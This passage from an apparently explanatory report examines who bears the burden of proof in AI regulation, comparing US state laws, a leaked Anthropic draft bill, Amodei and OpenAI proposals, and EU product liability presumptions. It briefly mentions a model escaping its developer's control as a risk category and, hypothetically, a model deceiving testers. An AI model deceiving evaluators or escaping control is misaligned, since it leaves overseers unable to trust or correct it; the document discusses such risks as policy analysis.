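But a regulator can't measure danger directly, so it has to grade systems by something it can measure. Raman and colleagues call a model's capabilities an imperfect stand-in for its risk, and computing power is even less reliable, since better methods can make a small model as capable as an older large one. Grading also doesn't settle what to do if nobody can show that the most powerful systems are safe. The regulator must then either ban them or accept weaker evidence where the possible loss is greatest.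 And moving up in stages is reassuring only if a system's behaviour at one stage is a good guide to its behaviour at the next.

### Who must prove what under current rules and proposals

Current US rules mostly require developers to publish and report, while some recent proposals would require evidence before development continues.

| Rule or proposal | Who must do or show what | If they fail |
|---|---|---|
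| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Supporters of building it need broad scientific consensus that it is safe, and strong public support | The ban stays |
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents; Illinois adds audits | Penalties |
| Anthropic's leaked draft, October 2026 | The government shows a court a foreseeable and imminent risk of mass harm | The model stays available |
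| Amodei's outline, November 2026 | Developers assess risks and admit outside testers | The government may block risky training |
| OpenAI leaders' proposal, November 2026 | Developers show adequate safeguards before passing each capability limit | AI stays below the limit |

The Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. This puts the whole burden of proof on the people who want to build it. Scientists could agree that a system is safe while the public still doesn't want it. The statement doesn't specify who would decide when there is enough agreement. AI researchers disagree so widely about the risk that the ban would probably last a long time.

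By contrast, SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The developer doesn't have to convince anyone that the resulting risk is low or get permission to release a model. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has similar requirements but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, from 2028. An audit lets outsiders check a company's claims, but it doesn't require the company to make a convincing safety case before release.

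These laws impose light burdens, and they help most with the lack of evidence. A regulator that later wants to justify stricter rules can draw on published frameworks and incident reports. But a duty to report a serious failure within three days is of little use if the first such failure is irreversible.

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would put the burden of proof on the government when it wants to block a model. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court of a foreseeable and imminent risk involving more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to Hashim, the court would decide every question without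 deferring to the department or the independent evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

The word "imminent" is especially important when nobody understands the system. The department's best evidence might be that a model deceived testers and that experts see a 5% chance of disaster within two years. Under the break-even rule, that could easily justify a temporary block, but a court might well decide the danger isn't imminent. The draft would also let companies pay their evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding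 audits at the lowest price.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and courts should guard against its abuse, but the bar can't be so high that nobody ever uses it. He compared the procedure with emergency court orders against dangerous workplaces. Mowshowitz answered that workplace dangers are ordinary, whereas some mistakes with AI can't be undone, so the government should take a model down first and argue later. He noted that even for workplaces, officials can get a temporary order without notifying the employer.

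In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before foreign nationals could use its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then blocked access for all users. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of export controls. A Cato Institute commentary complained that the administration had given no public explanation. A government that can do this without giving reasons could use the power to punish a company it dislikes.

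One compromise would follow the workplace law, under which a temporary order issued without notice lasts at most five days. Officials could block a model briefly on fairly weak evidence, but would have to meet a higher standard to extend the block. A mistaken block of a few days does much less harm than a mistaken permanent one, so a short block should require less proof. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the draft's provisions overriding state laws, and Cimino welcomed further discussion of the other disputed parts.

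The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require licensed evaluators. Hashim considers it much stronger than Anthropic's draft, though both would override the three state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have worked on a separate draft that would let the government block unsafe models and give AI companies a duty of care. Under a duty of care, the person suing usually has to show that the company was careless, so the burden of proof may stay with the victim.

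Amodei's proposals go further than the Anthropic draft. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Cimino had said in October that some of the ideas about pacing were too new to write into legislation. The outlined law would require developers to produce much more evidence, but how much control the government gains depends on what officials would have to prove before blocking a training run. A fixed wait gives evaluators time to look for problems without requiring anyone to prove anything, though 60 to 90 days would be of little use if they needed a year.

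OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman came closer to affirmative safety later that month. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. If the evidence fell short, development would stop at that level. This graded standard puts the burden of proof on builders, but its strength would depend on who decides whether the safeguards are adequate. If the companies judged one another, each would have a reason to be lenient, hoping for the same in return.

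### Presumptions in European product liability

The EU has changed the burden of proof for people who have already suffered harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers software as well as physical goods. A claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

Suppose a patient sues the maker of an AI system that missed a tumour. To prove that a defect caused the mistake, the patient might have to explain what went on inside the network. Under Article 10 of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the patient shows that what it would presume is likely, but still faces excessive difficulties in proving it after the maker has disclosed evidence. These difficulties may come particularly from technical or scientific complexity. The directive's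 introductory text gives the example of a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The maker can try to rebut the presumption. A court must also presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose evidence it has been ordered to produce.

Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put the directive into national law, and the new rules apply only to products that reach the market after that date. So as of early December, nobody knows how readily courts will find a claimant's difficulties with an AI system excessive. In the United States, a House Democrat has proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

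The EU presumptions address the claimant's lack of insight, so a patient could benefit from them even if the maker understood the system perfectly. A maker that doesn't understand its own system may find it harder to rebut the presumption, so its ignorance can increase its risk of liability. But the directive also gives makers a defence if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the maker's control, although member states can limit this defence. What the particular company knew is irrelevant to the defence. If nobody in the field could have found a flaw in a model, the general ignorance about deep learning might protect the company that sold it.

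Liability also does little to deter the largest harms. It can't be enforced after human extinction, and a company worth $1 trillion has no more to lose from a disaster that causes $50 trillion in damage than from one that causes $1 trillion.
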